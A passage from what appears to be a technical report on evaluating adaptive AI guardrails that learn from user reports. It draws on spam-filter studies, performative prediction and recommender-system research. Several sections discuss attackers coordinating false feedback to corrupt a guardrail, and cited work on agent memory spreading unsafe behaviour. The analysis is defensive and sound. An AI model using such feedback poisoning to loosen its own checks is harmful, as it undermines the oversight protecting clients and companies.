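| Desktop filter that matches mail against reported spam | 6.64% | 0.29% | 5.98% |
| Webmail filter (method undisclosed) | 0.81% | 0.14% | 1.03% |
| SpamAssassin, which partly uses patterns in the text | 16.70% | 18.86% | 31.36% |

Within each row, all the filters blocked the same share of good mail. Naive Bayes, a simple method, removed nearly all of the desktop filter's errors, while logistic regression, which is usually more accurate, repeated most of them. Both did worse than SpamAssassin when they learned from it, probably because its errors depended on wording that they could also detect. SpamAssassin also missed far more spam than the desktop filter, so this may not be the whole explanation. A guardrail that uses a strong language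 model to generalise from reports is good at finding patterns, and could also learn patterns in the reports' errors.

### Errors with a common cause

Many people can mislabel the same kinds of email. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SpamOrHam*, describes a website where the public labelled messages from the 2005 TREC collection. Many participants marked genuine e-cards and US Airways marketing as spam, and many took a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one. If users of a shared filter made the same mistakes, the filter might block the airline's mail for everyone or let through more fraud. Graham-Cumming warns that it could perform worse than a filter with no feedback. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* also found that errors in spam labels depend substantially on content, and notes that real errors are seldom uniform.

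In other cases, people disagree about the right answer. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, studied 2.67 million messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled from their own incoming mail. They grouped near-identical messages into campaigns and found that between 8.1% and 21.2% of all messages belonged to campaigns whose recipients disagreed about the label. The lower figure counts only campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. The higher figure counts any disagreement, and therefore includes some careless clicks.

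When recipients disagree about the same message, a filter that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong for some of them. Chang and colleagues put the minimum error at 1.54% of all mail. Their figures imply slightly more, about 1.6%, because at least a fifth of the 8.1% of mail that recipients disagree about would get an answer its recipient disagreed with.

The researchers also replaced each campaign's labels with the majority label. This barely improved the filter when done in the training data, but it raised the score considerably when done in the test data, even though the filter worked no better for its users. Settling disputed test labels by majority vote can inflate a guardrail's score in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may disagree, blame the wrong cause or report a preference as a safety problem, but their simulation includes only random flips.

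Several reports can also describe the same event. If the insurer's guardrail blocks an email to a repair firm, the employee, a supervisor and the firm might all complain. These are three opinions about one email, and they may not be independent if the complainants have discussed it.

Finally, people can coordinate false reports. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) notes that spammers can open accounts with a public email service and mark their own messages as good. In one simulation, the researchers made 20% or 40% of users malicious by giving them random labels. This damaged the filters, but a filter that combined shared and personal parts did better than a purely shared one if it had enough memory. Random labels are hard for the personal part to handle because they contain no consistent habit to learn. But they probably harm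 the shared part less than a campaign in which every account marks the same kind of spam as good.

Tests of current guardrails give little evidence about such manipulation. *Persona Guardrail* describes a system in production at Uber that uses live traffic and feedback to refine its lists of allowed and blocked requests. Its threat model covers outsiders who send malicious requests but does not mention anyone trying to corrupt the feedback. Nguyen and colleagues cite several 2026 studies in which experience stored in an AI agent's memory spread unsafe behaviour, which suggests that the risk is real.

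### What five reports are worth

LiSA's evidence gate accepts a broad rule after five supporting reports if no report contradicts it. Suppose each report has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five reports are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If all five repeat one person's judgement, the probability is 0.2, which is 625 times as high.

When reports are independent, disagreement between them also reveals errors. Only about a third of independent sets of five would be unanimous, and about one in 1,000 of those would be wrong. Five copies of one judgement always agree, so every set would pass the gate and one in five would be wrong.

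Most groups of reports fall somewhere between these extremes. If any two reports have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n reports is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent reports. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent reports that would give equally precise evidence, is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between reports is 0.3, 20 reports are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent ones. As the number of reports grows, the effective sample size approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a million such reports would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

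| Correlation r | Value of 5 reports | Value of 20 reports | Upper limit | Probability that five reports are all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None | 0.00032 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.0035 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probabilities in the last column assume that each topic has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 20%. They depend on this assumption as well as on the correlation, r. If the five reports instead had a 30% chance of all copying one judgement and were otherwise independent, r would still be 0.3, but the probability would be 0.06.

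If 20 uncontradicted reports support a rule, LiSA's formula gives it a confidence of 0.87. If the formula counted them as three because they were correlated, the confidence would be 0.47, below the 0.55 the rule needs. At that correlation, no number of reports from one cluster could raise the confidence to 0.55.

Data from Cormack and Kołcz suggest how large r might be. For each of 80,476 messages, they drew two votes from the SpamOrHam website. Each set of votes disagreed with TREC's labels on about 6.9% of messages. If the disagreements were independent, both votes would have differed from TREC's label on about 380 messages, but they did so on 1,467. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, at which 20 votes on one message would be worth about four independent ones. The correlation between voters' errors would be lower if some of the shared disagreements were TREC's mistakes. It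 could be much higher among colleagues who discuss an incident before reporting it than among these voters, who were members of the public using a website.

### Spam filters with human labels

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested filters that were nearly perfect with accurate feedback, including recent TREC winners. They trained the filters on labels with uniform random errors and on labels from people who had voted on SpamOrHam and were wrong 6.7% of the time by TREC's standard. Both kinds of error made the filters substantially worse. The researchers' changes to the filters worked well against random errors but less well against human ones. For example, a support vector machine with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely it fits individual labels, performed well with random errors but was mediocre with human ones.

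Cormack and Kołcz later argued that mistakes in the answer key had exaggerated this difference. They trained 17 filters on the volunteers' labels and combined the filters' outputs into a new answer key. The table compares the two keys, with each filter adjusted to make both kinds of error equally often.

| Filter | Modification | Error by TREC's key | Error by the combined key |
|---|---|---|---|
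| SVM | None | 5.99% | 5.37% |
| SVM | Stronger regularisation | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Logistic regression | None | 4.27% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | Slower learning | 2.13% | 1.26% |
| Logistic regression | Eight copies, each trained on an eighth of the labels | 2.18% | 1.30% |
| Naive Bayes | None | 4.62% | 3.60% |
| Naive Bayes | Eight copies, each trained on an eighth of the labels | 4.84% | 3.88% |

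With accurate labels, logistic regression had an error rate below 0.5% on this collection. The helpful modifications all reduce the influence of any one label. Cormack and Kołcz conclude that filters perform about as well with human labeling errors as with random ones.

This conclusion depends on the study's definition of a correct answer, which is the majority opinion of the population that the volunteers came from. If most volunteers wrongly think that airline marketing is spam, a filter that learns this counts as correct. The study is therefore good evidence that a filter can tolerate individual mistakes, but not shared ones. A company's policy determines the right answers for its guardrail, even if most employees misunderstand it, so TREC's answer key is the closer comparison. Even when measured against that key, stronger regularisation reduced the SVM's error by about 70%.

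The best method also depended on the data. The unmodified SVM came last of the 17 filters on the TREC collection, but third of 11 on private mail from the CEAS challenge, where recipients had labelled their own messages. Training eight copies of a filter on separate parts of the private mail reduced logistic regression's error from 7.94% to 2.57% but raised the SVM's from 2.69% to 5.12%, as scored by the combined key.

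Simpler filters may be safer when labels are poor. *Going Mini* (Sculley and Cormack, 2009) tested filters that used between 2 and 64 features of a message instead of the usual million or so. Human labels were wrong for 4%, 5% and 16% of the training messages in the three collections. On two of the collections, including the one with 16% errors, several of the small filters trained on these labels beat an SVM that used all the features. A small filter has less capacity to memorise wrong labels, but it could still learn a simple mistake that many people share.

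### Remedies and their costs

Suppose the insurer's employees send 60 reports in a week asking for the guardrail to let claim files go to outside consultants. One employee sent 40 of them, four about each of ten blocked emails. Fifteen colleagues each reported the same blocked email, and five people in other departments each reported a different one. The amount of evidence depends on whether the company counts reports, people or blocked emails.

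| Counting method | Supports |
|---|---|
| Count every report | 60 |
| Remove repeat reports by one person about one email | 30 |
| Count each person once | 21 |
| Count each email once | 16 |
| Count each person once and each email once | 7 |

Removing duplicates is easy when reports have a case number. Otherwise, software has to recognise similar cases, as Chang and colleagues did with fingerprints based on important words. An attacker may be able to avoid a match by rewording the messages. Removing duplicates also discards information about how many people an error affects, so the company should keep the full count of reports to decide which problem to fix first.

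Capping each person's weight prevents a few busy reporters from dominating, which is a common risk. Attenberg and colleagues found that most users label very little while a few label a great deal. But a cap also gives a compliance officer no more influence than a new employee, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes giving more influence to people whose past reports were reliable. An attacker could still build a good record on easy cases before sending false reports, and honest newcomers would have little influence at first.

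Personal settings can resolve some disagreements by letting the answer differ between users. In Attenberg and colleagues' tests on Yahoo! mail, a filter with personal components left about 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared one. With enough memory, even users who had provided few or no labels benefited. A guardrail could learn which harmless reminders an employee wants, but it should not let employees exempt themselves from rules that protect clients.

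Grouping reports by incident keeps multiple complaints about one event from being counted separately, but it slows learning. If each incident draws three reports on average, a gate that needs five incidents will wait about three times as long as one that needs five reports. Poor grouping can also merge separate attacks into one incident and hide how serious they are.

None of these methods helps if all seven remaining supports in the example rest on the same misreading of company policy. An independent reviewer might catch the mistake by checking the proposed rule against the policy. If 20% of proposed rules are wrong and the reviewer approves a tenth of those, about 2% of all proposals would be wrong rules that were approved. The reviewer should not belong to the team that sent the reports, and should judge some of the cases before seeing what the reports recommend. Reviewing rules takes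 less time than reviewing every report, but it requires someone who knows the policy. The paid raters in Sculley and Cormack's 2009 study spent an average of 16 seconds on each message, and 16% of their labels for one collection were wrong.

Delaying an update gives people time to send opposing reports. The delay helps little if the later reports come from the same group as the earlier ones, and it prolongs any real attack.

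LiSA allows different thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, so a company could require more evidence before loosening the guardrail than before tightening it. Wrongly refused employees would then wait longer for a correction, and an attacker could more easily use false reports to block legitimate work. VEPA deactivates a rule when later labels contradict it, which can remove a bad rule sooner, but only if someone notices the harm and provides a correct label.

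### A report generator with clustered errors

In a more realistic simulation, simulated people would judge each case themselves and report it only when they disagreed with the guardrail. Some of their reports would be mistaken complaints about correct decisions, which LiSA's simulation leaves out.

Wrong reports can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a guardrail decides 98% of cases correctly and the people who see its decisions misjudge 5% of them. If they report every disagreement, 1,000 decisions produce 49 wrong reports and 19 correct ones, so 72% of the reports are wrong. The share would be lower if people paid less attention to decisions that caused no trouble. Even so, a 20% flip rate is not necessarily a severe test.

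The generator could work as follows:

1. Draw an error rate for each topic from a beta distribution with parameters p(1 − r)/r and (1 − p)(1 − r)/r. The average error rate is then p, and any two judgements on the same topic have a correlation of r. If r is zero, give every topic the error rate p.
2. For each decision, draw the number of people who notice it, with separate settings for false allows, false refusals and correct decisions. Choose busy reporters more often than others.
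3. Let some of these people copy the first person's judgement. The others judge for themselves and are wrong at the topic's error rate. On disputed topics, they follow their own department's view.
4. Send a report from each person who disagrees with the guardrail and is willing to report it.
5. In some runs, add a group of accounts that all send the same false label about one topic within a few hours.

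| Parameter | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Average error rate, p | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Correlation within a topic, r | 0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| People who notice each incident | 1, 3, 10 |
| Share of later judgements that copy the first | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Share of reports from the busiest 1% of people | 1%, 20%, 50% |
| Share of cases on disputed topics | 0%, 8%, 21% |
| Accounts in a coordinated campaign | 0, 5, 50 |

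The values for disputed topics come from the Hotmail study, and the others are starting points. To measure the effect of clustering alone, the evaluator should hold p constant while raising r. With p at 20% and r at 0.3, about 12% of topics would have an error rate above 50%, whereas no topic would have an error rate above 20% if errors were independent.

Results will vary between runs, because a high error rate does more harm on a common or dangerous topic than on a rare, harmless one. The evaluator should therefore run the simulation many times and publish both the average and the worst tenth of results, with separate scores for each topic.

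A company can estimate r from its own reports. It could take a few hundred incidents that at least two people judged, have a reviewer determine the right answers, and count how often two people were wrong about the same incident. Comparing this count with the number expected from independent errors gives the correlation, as it did for the SpamOrHam votes. The sample should include people who saw a decision and did not complain, because people who report an incident have already decided that the guardrail was wrong.

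## How a safeguard changes its own traffic and feedback

In a simulation with a fixed stream, the same cases arrive whatever the guardrail decides, even if the report generator is realistic. In live use, a refusal can hide evidence, drive away an honest user or lead an attacker to look for another way in. This feedback coupling violates replay's assumption that one decision does not influence later events. Testing on a fixed stream can therefore make a guardrail look better or worse than it is and reverse the ranking of two guardrails.

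### Outcomes that a refusal hides

If the insurer's guardrail allows an email to a new repair firm, the company may later discover that the firm was a fraud, but if the guardrail blocks the email, nobody learns what the firm would have done with the file. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that person.

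The missing outcomes matter most when a company is considering a more lenient guardrail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender with this problem. The lender could use repayment records to check a proposed AI system's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, but had no such records for loans that the system would have approved and the officers had refused.

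Suppose a proposed replacement for the current guardrail would refuse 200 logged cases that the current one allowed. If 150 of these turned out to be harmful, the replacement would make 100 fewer errors on them. It would also allow 300 cases that the current one refused. If all 300 were harmless, the replacement would make 400 fewer errors in total, but if all were harmful, it would make 200 more. It makes fewer errors overall only if fewer than 200 of the 300 are harmful, and the logs alone can't show whether that is true.

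Comparing several decision-makers can narrow this range. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and so reveal more outcomes. D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which combines the outcomes from both arms of a randomised trial and gives a tighter range than the more lenient arm alone. A company could randomly assign cases to a strict or a lenient guardrail, if it could accept the extra harm. However, the method assumes that the decision on one case doesn't affect the outcome of another.

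Live traffic doesn't come with an answer key, as a benchmark does. Staff can supply the right answer when it follows from company policy and the content of the email, but not when it depends on how the recipient would have behaved.

### Rules that influence their own evidence

A learned rule can also affect what evidence the company collects about it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that later evidence about a broad LiSA rule depends partly on whether the gate let the rule through earlier, and that their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this dependence.

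LiSA updates a rule's counts of supports and contradictions when someone reports an error on a case where the guardrail model saw the rule. Correct decisions aren't reported, so if the model follows the rule and the reports are accurate, these cases can only add contradictions.

Suppose a rule with five supports has just passed the gate, covers 50 cases a day and is right 98% of the time. It causes about one error a day. The first reported error lowers its confidence from 0.61 to 0.48, so the gate blocks the rule. The guardrail may then repeat the mistakes the rule had prevented. New reports of those mistakes lead to similar rules, which LiSA merges with the old one, and the added supports can let it pass again. The rule could switch on and off repeatedly while its accuracy stayed the same.

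Kim and colleagues' simulation has this loop because each method receives reports only on its own errors. The loop probably did little damage there, since the surviving rules often reached high confidence within the five or ten days of the test. Kim and colleagues also expect the problem to be smaller because LiSA regularly rebuilds its memory. Contradictions would have more time to build up in a deployment that lasts for months. Random audits avoid the loop because reviewers label correct decisions too.

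### How honest users react

An employee whose request is wrongly refused may rephrase it, stop using the agent or stop reporting errors. The guardrail studies don't measure any of these reactions, so the figures here are invented to show how each could distort a test.

Users who rephrase refused requests add cases to the traffic. Suppose 1,000 employees each make one legitimate request and the guardrail refuses 10% of them. Everyone who is refused tries again, up to twice, and each new version has a 50% chance of another refusal. The log then contains 1,150 attempts and 175 refusals, a false refusal rate of 15.2%, but only 25 employees (2.5%) never get through. Replaying the original requests would give 10%, which measures neither the number of interruptions nor the number of employees who never got their work done. Employees will also learn which wording works and use it from the start,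 so the phrases that caused the errors will become rarer.

A guardrail's error rate can fall without any improvement in the guardrail when people it often wrongly refuses stop using the agent. Suppose two departments each send 500 legitimate requests a day, and the guardrail wrongly refuses 2% from one and 20% from the other. The overall rate is 11%. If the second department then sends half as many requests, the rate falls to 8% and the number of false refusals falls from 110 to 60 a day, although the agent has become less useful to the company.

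People may also stop reporting because earlier reports had no visible effect. If the share of errors they report drops from 50% to 10%, 100 false refusals a week produce 10 reports instead of 50. A manager could mistake this for an 80% drop in false refusals. With fewer reports, corrections also take longer, which may discourage more people from reporting.

### Attackers move to what gets through

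Attackers have a stronger reason to adapt, because they gain only when an attack gets through. Suppose harmful cases follow two patterns, A and B, and 80% of them follow A. One guardrail catches A very well but B poorly, while another catches both equally well.

| Guardrail | Misses on A | Misses on B | All misses, fixed 80/20 mix | All misses after half of A's users switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
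| Uneven | 5% | 60% | 16% | 38% |
| Even | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On a fixed stream, the uneven guardrail misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% of harmful cases and ranks ahead of the even one. If half of A's users switch to B, the mix becomes 40% A and 60% B. The uneven guardrail then misses 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38% and ranks behind the even one, although neither guardrail has changed. Attackers have no reason to switch under the even guardrail.

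The ranking reverses if more than one in eleven (about 9%) of A's users switch. A fixed benchmark can't show whether this will happen, but reporting a separate miss rate for each pattern would let readers work out the result for any mix of A and B. They would also know that the uneven guardrail never misses more than 60% of any such mix, though this limit would not apply if attackers found a third pattern.

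### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a mathematical framework for models that change the data they will later face. Let θ stand for the guardrail's current settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and right answers while those settings are in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on case z, the performative risk is the average loss on the traffic that results from using the guardrail:

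PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A fixed benchmark uses the same distribution D for every θ. In the example, the uneven guardrail has a risk of 16% on the benchmark and a performative risk of 38%.

The framework defines the best model in two ways. A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is measured on the traffic it produces, which is called performative risk. A performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model on the traffic that the stable model produces, so retraining on that traffic would not change it.

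Some problems have no stable solution. Suppose the company has only the two guardrails above, and each month it chooses the one that would have done better on last month's harmful cases. Suppose also that attackers return to the 80/20 mix whenever the even guardrail is in use.

| Guardrail in use | Harmful cases that month | Its miss rate | The other guardrail's miss rate on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
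| Uneven | 40% A, 60% B | 38% | 20% |
| Even | 80% A, 20% B | 20% | 16% |

The guardrail that is not in use always looks better in the data, so the company switches every month and misses 29% of harmful cases on average. The company would do better to keep the even guardrail, which is performatively optimal, and ignore the apparent gain from switching.

Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may not be optimal. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, predictions partly fulfil themselves. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1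 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The expected squared error is 0.1875 at the stable value and 0.1833 at the optimum. The gap is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal.

The optimal model does better in this example partly because its stronger predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. This is a reason not to rely on performative risk alone for a guardrail. A guardrail could lower its average loss by driving away legitimate users whose requests are hard to judge, unless the loss also counts the work those users no longer do.

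Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by a given amount, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive so that there is one best model for any given data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth. If it is 1 or more, retraining can go back and forth forever. A second theorem shows that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to ε/γ, provided that the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data.

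The convergence theorem offers little reassurance about current adaptive guardrails, because in LiSA and VEPA a new rule can change many decisions at once, and the count of wrong decisions is not a smoothly curved function of the settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This version suits written rules better, because rules that are worded differently but always give the same decisions should lead to the same traffic. The original framework also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data distribution, which would not hold if attackers remember what worked against an earlier guardrail.

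### Regret against an opponent who reacts

Joulani and colleagues' guarantees about delayed reports use ordinary regret, which compares a learner with a fixed alternative on the same cases. If an opponent reacts to the learner's choices, the alternative would have faced different cases. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret is then based on an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the learner's real choices while the learner secretly makes others.

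They therefore define policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative as well. Let x₁, …, x_t be the learner's choices up to time t, and let the loss f_t depend on all of them. Compared with always choosing y, the two measures add up these differences over time:

ordinary regret: f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)

policy regret: f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y)

Full regret uses the y that makes the sum largest. In the guardrail example, the even guardrail misses 200 of 1,000 harmful cases. The uneven one would have missed only 160 of the same cases, so the company's ordinary regret for not using it is 40. But if the company had used the uneven guardrail and attackers had switched, it would have missed 380. Policy regret relative to the uneven guardrail is −180, so the company was right not to use it.

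Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent looks only at the learner's first choice. If the learner happens to choose a particular action, it loses one point in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because changing any later choice would not have reduced the losses, but policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because a different first choice would have avoided them all. A guardrail could face a similar situation if a single early false allow gave an attacker lasting access.

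Better guarantees are possible when the opponent's reaction depends only on the last m choices. The learner keeps each choice for a block of rounds longer than m, then learns from the average loss over the block. A learner with regret of order √T after T rounds then has policy regret of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, these are 100 and about 460.

For the same reason, a company should probably keep a new guardrail in use long enough to see how people react before judging it. If attackers take a week to respond and the company updates its guardrail every day, it will judge each version mostly on traffic that older versions influenced. However, waiting to update the guardrail prolongs any current attack.

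### A runaway loop

A system that chooses where to inspect can collect data that increasingly supports a false pattern. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple model of police patrols. Each day, software sends an officer to one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer discovers goes into the record and makes another visit to that area more likely.

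Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of recorded crimes, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from area A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The formula depends on past records as well as crime rates, because the records determine where the officer goes. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. An accurate system would send 47.6% of patrols to A. If the records start out equal, 47.6% of newly recorded crimes will come from A, but this lowers A's share of the records and so of future visits. When A's share has fallen to 30%, only 28% of newly recorded crimes come from A. Eventually, all patrols go to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records.

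Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer went, so they weaken the feedback loop. With the same crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these results.

| Weight of residents' reports in the record | Long-run share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

The same loop could arise if a company sent reviewers to the kinds of cases where they had previously found the most guardrail errors. Two kinds of cases with error rates of 10% and 11% might eventually receive very different amounts of attention. User complaints would help, but if they made up only 1% of the evidence, most of the distortion would remain.

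Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If one of two areas receives 90% of visits and the other 10%, the software drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in the first area and 10% in the second. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates. This is rejection sampling, like the adjustment for unequal probabilities in replay. A company could instead keep every error that its reviewers find and divide its weight by the probability of reviewing that kind of case, which would preserve rare examples of harm. Both methods require every kind of case to have some chance of review.

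The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, with historical crime records from Oakland and estimates of drug use there. Of the patrols sent to the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 56.7% should have gone to the top area. PredPol's share varied widely between runs and did not settle at this value, but with the correction it fluctuated around it. This is good evidence that the loop can affect more complex software, but the researchers assumed that both patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail when reporting is biased, as it probably would be for a guardrail.

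### What a fixed stream does well

A fixed stream removes all these reactions, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used one to study how guardrails learn. Any difference between two methods' scores must then come from the methods or from chance. Other researchers can repeat the test, and removing one component shows what it contributed.

Testing guardrails on the same cases also makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose two guardrails each make errors on about 10% of 1,000 cases, and only one of them is wrong on 2% of the cases. The standard error of the difference between their error rates is about 0.45 percentage points. If each guardrail faced a separate set of 1,000 cases, as it might in live use, the standard error would be about 1.34 points.

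A fixed stream can therefore support claims that one method learns more than another from the same evidence, that an evidence gate protects against a given pattern of wrong labels, or that an update has damaged earlier abilities. If the cases are representative, it can also estimate how a guardrail will perform just after release, before anyone has reacted to it. In performative prediction, the model that is best on a fixed distribution is also stable and optimal if D(θ) is the same for every θ. A fixed stream could therefore stay accurate for longer when people have little chance to react, such as when an agent processes a set list of documents overnight.

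Offline simulation gives much weaker evidence about error rates after months of use, especially against attackers. It can also favour a guardrail with one serious weakness, as the uneven guardrail shows.

### Simulators that react

Perdomo and colleagues built a reactive simulator for credit scoring. It takes a loan applicant from a real dataset, works out how that person would change their application to get a better score, and passes the changed application to the lender. Each applicant balances the benefit of a lower predicted risk of default against the cost of making changes. The best response for each feature that the applicant can change is

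new value = old value − ε × θ

where θ is the weight that the lender's formula gives to the feature. Applicants can change the number of credit lines they have open, for example, but not their age.

This simulator assumes that applicants know the lender's formula, choose the best response to it, and remain exactly as likely to default as before. The researchers also choose ε, which determines how easily people can adapt. In the theory, ε helps determine whether retraining converges, so if a simulation used only one value, that choice could largely determine its conclusion. Perdomo and colleagues tested several values.

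Other models need different assumptions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes performative prediction, which assumes that people's data change smoothly with the model, from approaches that specify what people want. Neither assumption fits a guardrail easily. A small change to a rule may suddenly open a gap that many attackers use, and an employee may not know why the guardrail refused a request, let alone how best to respond.

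A simulator could use language models to play the employees and attackers, which would produce more varied reactions than a formula. But the simulator's assumptions would be harder to see, because they would be partly in the instructions and partly in the models' default behavior. A simulated employee might rephrase a request ten times when a real one would give up after two. A model with safety training might also be a less persistent attacker than a person with something to gain.

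Nguyen and colleagues say VEPA could run in interactive benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where a refusal could change what the agent does next. Such tests would cover reactions within a task, but not those that develop over weeks or months, such as employees losing trust in an agent or attackers returning with a new approach.

Evaluators can make a reactive simulation easier to interpret by first running it with all reactions turned off, which should reproduce the result on the fixed stream. They can then strengthen one reaction at a time, using the same simulated people and random numbers for every guardrail to keep the comparison precise. Reporting the point at which the ranking changes is more useful than reporting a single score from one assumed reaction. In the two-pattern example, the company only needs to judge whether more than 9% of A's users are likely to switch, rather than forecast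 exactly how many attackers will.

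## Offline and live results in recommender systems

The LiSA and VEPA studies did not compare their simulated scores with results from live use. Recommender systems, which choose the articles, products or films that each user sees, probably have the longest record of such comparisons. Some offline scores have predicted live results well, but in other cases the system that scored best offline did worst with real users.

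### The two kinds of test

In the usual offline test, researchers hide some entries in a log of what people read, watched or bought, and check how well a system predicts them from the rest. A common score is recall@20, the share of hidden entries that appear among the system's top 20 recommendations. In a live test, or A/B test, a company assigns users at random to different systems and compares outcomes such as the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that users click.

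*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls offline evaluation the dominant approach in research and notes that most academics have no access to live tests. Companies often use both offline and live tests. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a funnel that uses offline tests, which need few resources, to discard most candidates. The few that remain go on to live experiments that take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects. If the offline tests discard the candidate that would have done best, the live experiments can't correct the mistake.

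### Why the results differ

A log contains reactions only to items that people came across, a problem known as exposure bias. If the old system never showed a film, few people in the log will have watched it. A new system then gets little credit for recommending the film, however much users would have liked it.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much gaps in logged feedback can distort offline rankings of models. They ranked versions of 45 models on ordinary logs and again on much fuller feedback, from people who had judged many extra films or watched nearly every video in a set of 3,327. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For films it was at most 0.43, so the two rankings put at most about 72% of model pairs in the same order.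 For videos it was negative in every version of the offline test, so models that ranked higher on the ordinary log tended to rank lower on the fuller feedback.

Neither result is conclusive. The fuller feedback on films came from only 51 people, and the video test treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have disadvantaged some models.

Popularity bias is the tendency of offline tests to favour systems that recommend what many people would choose anyway. Suppose 30% of readers open the day's lead story without prompting. A system that always recommends this story correctly predicts what those readers will open, but leads to no extra reading. Another system might recommend a lesser-known story that only 5% would have opened unprompted, yet persuade another 10% to open it.

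Future leakage occurs when a system learns from events that happened after the choice it has to predict. In leave-one-out testing, researchers hide one choice at a time and keep all the others, including later ones. A system could then use someone's purchase of a phone case to "predict" that they had bought the phone a week earlier.

Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested remedies for the last two problems. They ran five versions of one recommendation method on each of five live services for 18 days. With leave-one-out testing, the version with the best recall was also the best live version 12.9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from a random choice. They then predicted each choice only from the same user's earlier choices and gave less weight to popular items. With the most successful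 weighting, which counted a choice of an item 100 times rarer about four times as much, the version that scored best offline was also the best live version 34.3% of the time.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 14 list lengths on each of the five services, so these percentages match 9 and 24 correct choices out of 70. Even with the improved test, about two-thirds of the choices were wrong. The study is only modest evidence that the remedies help, because the 70 choices are far from independent and the researchers picked the best of 21 weightings after seeing the live results.

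### News and travel

The best-known reversal of an offline result comes from a Swiss news site. *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) reports that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst live. Systems that profiled readers as they browsed raised the click-through rate by up to 35%. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015), explains that recommending popular stories has little effect because readers have often seen them elsewhere.

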